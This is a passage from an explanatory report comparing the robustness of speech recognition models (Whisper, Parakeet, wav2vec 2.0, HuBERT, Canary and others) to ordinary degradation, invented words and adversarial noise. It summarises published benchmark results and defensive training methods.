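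This comparison isn't very fair to CTC. The RNN-T group includes two Parakeets, which are strong models for other reasons, while the CTC group includes DeepSpeech and all the wav2vec 2.0 models. A fairer comparison uses models that differ in little except their output. The benchmark has three such pairs, two from NVIDIA and one built with the SpeechBrain toolkit. The table gives their WERD in points.

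| Model | Output design | Altered LibriSpeech | Meetings | Dinner parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parakeet 0.6B | CTC | 6.7 | 24.5 | 42.0 |
| Parakeet 0.6B | RNN-T | 6.1 | 26.9 | 44.4 |
| Parakeet 1.1B | CTC | 5.4 | 22.6 | 40.0 |
| Parakeet 1.1B | RNN-T | 4.0 | 26.4 | 41.6 |
| SpeechBrain Conformer | Sequence-to-sequence | 12.2 | 49.2 | 83.3 |
| SpeechBrain Conformer | RNN-T | 13.5 | 45.1 | 72.4 |

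On altered audiobooks, no pair differs by more than 1.4 points, which is much less than the gap between Parakeet and the audiobook-trained CTC models, which lose 10 points or more. Most of the RNN-T group's advantage must therefore come from Parakeet's training and size.

The ranking also reverses on recordings of real gatherings, where the CTC Parakeets lose less accuracy than the RNN-T ones at both sizes, by 1.6 to 3.8 points. The RNN-T design uses the text so far to predict what comes next, which should help with the orderly sentences of a novel but may mislead the model when people interrupt each other. The SpeechBrain pair fits this explanation, since its sequence-to-sequence model relies even more on the text so far and does much worse on dinner-party recordings. But Shah and colleagues don't list the training data for the SpeechBrain models, so this pair may be less well matched.

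### Invented and repeated words

When the audio is poor, a sequence-to-sequence decoder depends more on the words it has already written. One wrong word then makes related words more likely, and the transcript can drift into fluent sentences that nobody spoke. Repetition builds in the same way, because a phrase that has just appeared twice becomes more likely to appear again. The decoder stops only when it predicts an end marker or reaches a length limit.

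A CTC model is more constrained because it can output at most one letter per time step, so a short recording can't produce a page of text. When it fails, it tends to output misspelt fragments. An RNN-T can output several pieces of text at one step, but it still has to move through the audio from start to finish.

A word error rate (WER) above 100% means the model added words, because substituted and missing words together can't exceed the number of words spoken. If the WER is 150%, the model added at least 50 words for every 100 spoken. The number of added words per 100 spoken also can't exceed the WER, so a model with a low WER can't have added many.

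The table shows both limits applied to Whisper on the benchmark's audio processing tests, which cover resampling, amplification and filters. The recordings are audiobooks with one reader each, so the extra words can't have come from another speaker.

| Language | Whisper model | Parameters (millions) | Average WER | Added words per 100 spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Tiny | 39 | 147.6% | At least 47 |
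| Spanish | Base | 74 | 105.7% | At least 5 |
| Spanish | Large V2 | 1,550 | 19.9% | At most 19 |
| French | Base | 74 | 150.8% | At least 50 |
| French | Large V2 | 1,550 | 23.2% | At most 23 |
| German | Base | 74 | 114.2% | At least 14 |
| German | Large V2 | 1,550 | 21.6% | At most 21 |

In Spanish, Tiny adds more than twice as many words as the most Large V2 could have added, and so does Base in French. The German limits overlap, so they don't show which model adds more. Some added words may only be long words split in two, but that can hardly account for 50 in every 100. Larger size seems to protect Whisper against the worst of these failures, at least in languages that the small models already transcribe badly.

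The output design seems to matter too. The benchmark includes a Spanish wav2vec 2.0 model with 94 million parameters and CTC output. Its WER is much higher than Whisper Base's on clean Spanish audiobooks (25.7% against 14.8%) but much lower on the audio processing tests (58.1% against 105.7%). The small Whisper models also do particularly badly on these tests in English, so a difference in training may explain some of the gap.

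Large sequence-to-sequence models can still fail badly. Canary has a WER of 3.2% on clean Spanish audiobooks but about 208% on accented Spanish, which means it adds at least 108 words for every 100 spoken. Background noise didn't cause this failure, since Shah and colleagues had selected the accented recordings for good sound quality, and Whisper Large V2's WER rose by only 2.0 points on them. SpeechT5 does even worse on distant-microphone recordings of dinner parties, adding at least 434 words for every 100 spoken.

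CTC models can go over 100% too. The multilingual model MMS reaches 142% on those same microphones. But some of its extra words may be real speech from someone left out of the reference transcript, because dinner guests talk over one another.

For most users, invented text is more dangerous than an equal number of misspellings. A reader can see that "pashent takes asprin" is garbled, but has no way to spot a plausible sentence that the patient never said. WER counts both kinds of error equally, so when using a sequence-to-sequence model on poor recordings, it helps to count added words separately and look at the worst transcripts as well as the average.

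### Accuracy and robustness in recent models

Developers of recent small models often argue that good data and design can make up for a smaller model or fewer training hours. Their evidence is usually about general accuracy, but a model can rank high on ordinary recordings and still have serious weaknesses, as Canary does.

IBM's Granite Speech 5.0, from October 2026, for example, has 2 billion parameters and was trained on 390,000 hours of data, a little over half of Whisper's original total. IBM's paper *Granite-speech* (2025) describes earlier versions, made by training language models with 2 and 8 billion parameters to accept speech, using only public datasets. In English, they beat several competitors' models trained on private datasets orders of magnitude larger.

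That is good evidence against using hours to measure accuracy, but it doesn't show how much accuracy the models lose in an echoing room. Their design also gives some reason for caution, because a language model strongly favours likely wording. In the Amharic tests by Marilign and colleagues, the recogniser that did best on studio speech had a language-model decoder, and it did very badly on a simulated phone line. Granite may well do better, but only a test on altered audio would show it.

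Rumble-2-Flash is a much smaller model from the Dutch start-up Reson8. According to Reson8's *Rumble-2-Flash* (2026), it has 0.5 billion parameters, handles more than 40 languages and competes with models 3 to 60 times its size. It can transcribe an hour of audio in about half a second.

Reson8 reports one result on difficult audio. *Rumble-2-Flash、0.5B音声認識モデルで40言語超に対応* (2026), from the Japanese news site らぼまる, quotes the company as saying that its model is on par with NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe, which has 30 billion parameters, on 302 hours of call-centre recordings. This is a large test, and a tougher one than audiobooks because real calls combine narrow bandwidth, background chatter and hurried speech. If the result holds up elsewhere, a 60-fold difference in size did not affect the number of errors on those calls.

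The comparison still uses total errors, so without clean versions of the same calls, there's no way to tell whether Rumble-2-Flash handles damaged audio as well as Nemotron does or is better suited to the way people talk to call centres.

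## Does scale protect against deliberately crafted noise?

An adversarial perturbation is noise computed to make a speech recogniser fail, unlike the ordinary noise of fans or traffic. It is usually quiet enough for people to ignore. Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) point out in *Muting Whisper* that such noise could help hateful speech get past automatic moderation, but could also stop strangers from transcribing private conversations.

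An attacker can fit noise to a single recording. This noise exploits the exact sounds in that recording, so it generally does much less harm to any other. An attacker can also design one noise to work on many recordings, called universal noise. It suits live speech better because the attacker doesn't need to know in advance what the speaker will say, but it is harder to make effective.

Shah and colleagues included both white noise and crafted noise in Speech Robust Bench, at signal-to-noise ratios from 40 down to 10 dB. White noise is an equally hard test for every model, but they had to compute the crafted noise separately for each one, so a low error score can mean either that the model is robust or that the attack on it was poor.

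### A different order of models

The table compares nine English models. Lower is better in the last three columns. The scores for crafted noise are WER degradation (WERD) in points, without the adjustment for sound quality, because that adjustment would differ from model to model.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Training hours | Ordinary perturbations (NWERD) | Fitted noise (WERD) | Universal noise (WERD) |
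|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Large V2 | 1,550 | 680,000 | 13.0% | 53.6 | 6.2 |
| Parakeet RNN-T 1.1B | 1,100 | 64,000 | 15.0% | 69.1 | 10.9 |
| Whisper Medium | 769 | 680,000 | 15.4% | 56.6 | 3.7 |
| Parakeet CTC 1.1B | 1,100 | 64,000 | 15.9% | 71.2 | 8.4 |
| Canary | 1,000 | 85,000 | 17.5% | 61.7 | 14.8 |
| HuBERT X-Large | 964 | 60,000 | 33.5% | 36.8 | 13.9 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large, self-trained | 317 | 60,000 | 33.5% | 41.0 | 7.0 |
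| Whisper Base | 74 | 680,000 | 33.6% | 88.5 | 2.7 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 317 | 960 | 42.4% | 31.1 | 16.6 |

Wav2vec 2.0 Large ranks first on fitted noise, although it ranks last on ordinary perturbations. It has a fifth of Whisper Large V2's parameters and was trained on about a seven-hundredth as many hours of audio. The two Parakeets do well on ordinary perturbations but lose about 70 points on fitted noise. The ranking changes again on universal noise, where Whisper Base loses the least despite losing the most on fitted noise.

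Whether size helps depends on which models one compares. Whisper Large V2 loses 35 fewer points to fitted noise than Whisper Base, but 22 more than the much smaller wav2vec 2.0 Large.

### Audiobooks against TED talks

These averages hide a large difference between the two sets of recordings. The next table gives WERD for each set separately.

| Model | Fitted, LibriSpeech | Fitted, TED talks | Universal, LibriSpeech | Universal, TED talks |
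|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Base | 96.7 | 80.3 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| Whisper Small | 71.1 | 69.8 | 8.3 | 2.2 |
| Whisper Medium | 51.9 | 61.3 | 1.7 | 5.7 |
| Whisper Large V2 | 43.6 | 63.6 | 3.4 | 9.0 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base, 960 hours | 53.6 | 19.9 | 29.5 | 7.1 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large, 960 hours | 44.3 | 17.9 | 29.0 | 4.2 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large, self-trained, 60,000 hours | 58.0 | 24.0 | 12.5 | 1.5 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large, wider mix, 63,000 hours | 61.0 | 17.9 | 45.8 | 1.0 |
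| HuBERT Large | 50.0 | 13.9 | 34.9 | 0.7 |
| HuBERT X-Large | 54.4 | 19.1 | 26.7 | 1.2 |
| MMS | 44.6 | 53.1 | 6.2 | 0.0 |

On audiobooks, wav2vec 2.0 Large and Whisper Large V2 lose almost the same amount to fitted noise, so wav2vec 2.0 ranks first only because of its results on the TED talks. HuBERT Large loses 50.0 points on audiobooks and 13.9 on TED talks, while Whisper Large V2 does worse on the talks than on audiobooks. Canary's 61.7 in the first table comes from audiobooks alone, so Canary looks worse than it should next to the wav2vec 2.0 averages. Shah and colleagues don't give separate results for Parakeet.

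They conclude that models with CTC output resist crafted noise better than sequence-to-sequence models. The audiobook results offer little support for this, because the CTC models wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT lose between 44 and 61 points, while the two larger Whisper models, which are sequence-to-sequence, lose 44 and 52. MMS also has CTC output, yet it loses more on TED talks than on audiobooks. The two Parakeet models in the first table differ in output design but score within about two points of each other.

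Something about the wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT models made the fitted noise less effective on TED talks, but Shah and colleagues don't explain what. The attack itself may have worked badly. On the talks, wav2vec 2.0 Large loses 24.7 points to white noise but only 17.9 to the noise designed to defeat it. The white noise is 10 dB louder, so the comparison isn't exact, but the same difference in loudness applies on audiobooks, where the fitted noise does far more damage than white noise (44.3 points against 28.2).

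Within a model family, larger models usually hold up better against fitted noise. Whisper's losses on audiobooks shrink with each increase in size from Base to Large V2, though on TED talks Large V2 does slightly worse than Medium. The larger wav2vec 2.0 trained on 960 hours does better than the smaller one on both sets. HuBERT is again the exception, as its larger model loses more on both.

Training on more audio doesn't seem to help against fitted noise. Three versions of wav2vec 2.0 Large have the same architecture, but two were trained on over 60 times as much audio as the third, which had 960 hours. On audiobooks, those two lose about 30% less accuracy than the 960-hour version under ordinary perturbations, but 14 and 17 points more under fitted noise. Under fitted noise on TED talks, one loses 6 points more than the 960-hour version and the other loses exactly the same amount.

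Robustness to universal noise does not rise or fall steadily with model size. Whisper Base and Large V2 are level on audiobooks, and Base has the better average because of its results on TED talks. Shah and colleagues remark that it is harder with the smaller Whisper models to make one noise work on many recordings, but Whisper Tiny, the smallest, loses 22.5 points on audiobooks and 1.3 on TED talks.

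### What tests on Whisper found in 2022

Olivier and Raj (2022) had already compared Whisper's five sizes in *There is more than one kind of robustness*. They used 75 LibriSpeech recordings and included a SpeechBrain model trained only on LibriSpeech. The table gives plain WER.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Clean | White noise, 0 dB | Fitted noise, 40 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain | 165 | 2.4% | 89.1% | 63.2% |
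| Whisper Tiny | 39 | 5.8% | 93.2% | 96.1% |
| Whisper Base | 74 | 3.4% | 77.9% | 80.4% |
| Whisper Small | 244 | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% |
| Whisper Medium | 769 | 1.5% | 36.5% | 38.9% |
| Whisper Large | 1,550 | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% |

For every size of Whisper, the fitted noise at 40 dB, which is very faint, did slightly more damage than white noise as loud as the voice. Larger models made far fewer errors under both kinds of noise.

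The SpeechBrain model is the best comparison here for judging the effect of training data, because it is closest in size to Whisper Small and has a similar WER on clean audio. Whisper Small makes far fewer errors in white noise, but the two models have nearly the same error rate in fitted noise. Olivier and Raj conclude that Whisper's training gave it no extra protection against this kind of attack. The wav2vec 2.0 results in Speech Robust Bench are consistent with that conclusion. They aren't fully independent evidence, though, because Raj worked on both studies and Shah and colleagues used attack software that Olivier and Raj had released.

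Size gives less protection when the attacker wants the model to output a particular sentence. Olivier and Raj's attack succeeded on 82% of recordings for both Tiny and Large, and on 53% for Small. They tried only 17 recordings per model, so one recording changes the rate by six points. But the attack needed noise with about three times the amplitude on Large as on Tiny.

In one experiment, having more training data in a language may have helped Whisper Medium resist noise crafted to make it mistake which language it was hearing. The noise pushed the word error rate above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian, which have little training data, and raised it by 16 to 60 percentage points for English and Italian. But Medium also transcribes Armenian and Lithuanian worse without any attack, so the extra data may have improved its general accuracy more than its resistance.

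### A failed attack proves little

A successful attack shows that a model is vulnerable, but a model that resists one attack may still be vulnerable to a better one. Testing with only one kind of attack can also mislead about which type of model is safer. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, tested models that predate Whisper. Transformers (the type of network used in Whisper) resisted better than LSTMs, an older type, when the attack aimed simply to cause errors. When the attack aimed to make the model output a chosen sentence, the LSTMs resisted better. That attack succeeded every time on the transformers, but on only 66% of recordings with one LSTM model and 91% with the other.

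They also found that models with a decoder were harder to attack than models without one, and suggest that their deeper networks may only have made effective noise harder to find. Large models usually have more layers too, so they could also look more robust than they are.

Whisper's low scores for universal noise in Speech Robust Bench are misleading in this way. Whisper Medium lost only 1.7 points on LibriSpeech when the noise was mixed into the speech. Raina and colleagues instead put a short crafted sound before each recording, and Medium returned an empty transcript for 97.8% of their LibriSpeech recordings, and Tiny for 99.6%. Each model had its own sound, which worked on nearly any recording.

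Larger models resisted better when Raina and colleagues made the sound shorter or quieter. They also resisted better when set to translate speech into English. In that task, the sounds made for transcription silenced Tiny at least 94% of the time and Medium between 10% and 51% of the time. Raina and colleagues suggest that the larger and multilingual models had more training data. More data could explain why multilingual models resisted better than English-only ones, but not why Medium resisted better than Tiny, because OpenAI trained the multilingual versions of both on the same recordings.

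Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, tested similar sounds on Whisper's English-only Tiny and Small models. A sound made for either model had almost no effect on the other. They describe the larger Whisper models as more robust, but didn't test them.

Newer attacks carry over better from one model to another. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, crafted audio using only Whisper Small, which had a WER of 75% on it. The same audio gave a WER of 53% with a large Whisper, 42% with a wav2vec 2.0 model and 40% with a HuBERT model. The large Whisper's size may have given it some protection, or all three models may have done better only because they differ from Small, the model the audio was made for. Liao and colleagues also tested versions of Whisper Small that had been trained to resist earlier attacks. One earlier attack produced a WER below 10%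 on these versions, while the new attack still produced 67% to 71%.

### Training against crafted noise

Changing the training method can make a model much more robust to crafted noise without making it larger. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) tested four models in Polish, Portuguese and Arabic: Whisper Medium, the newer Whisper large-v3-turbo, a large multilingual wav2vec 2.0 and MMS. Noise fitted to each public model pushed its WER above 100% in all three languages, at a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 27 dB. MMS had a higher WER than the wav2vec 2.0 model in every language, despite having about three times as many parameters.

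Companies often train a public model further on their own recordings and keep the result private. Nafez and colleagues trained public models further in the same way, then attacked the new models with noise crafted using the originals. The table gives the average WER over the four models and three languages.

| Further training | Clean | Crafted noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recordings | 16.4% | 92.6% |
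| With crafted noise, standard method | 20.3% | 42.8% |
| With crafted noise, their method | 18.9% | 27.8% |

Their method lowers the WER under attack by 65 points but raises it by 2.5 points on clean audio. The 65-point reduction is about as large as the gap between Whisper Tiny and Large in Olivier and Raj's test, though the attacks differ. But further training on up to 1,000 hours of ordinary recordings left the models vulnerable.

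The protection is weaker against an attacker who knows the method and uses it to train a substitute model. In Polish and Portuguese, the protected models had word error rates of 37% to 49% on audio with noise crafted using such substitutes. A company worried about deliberate attacks should therefore test against attackers who know its defences, however large its model is.
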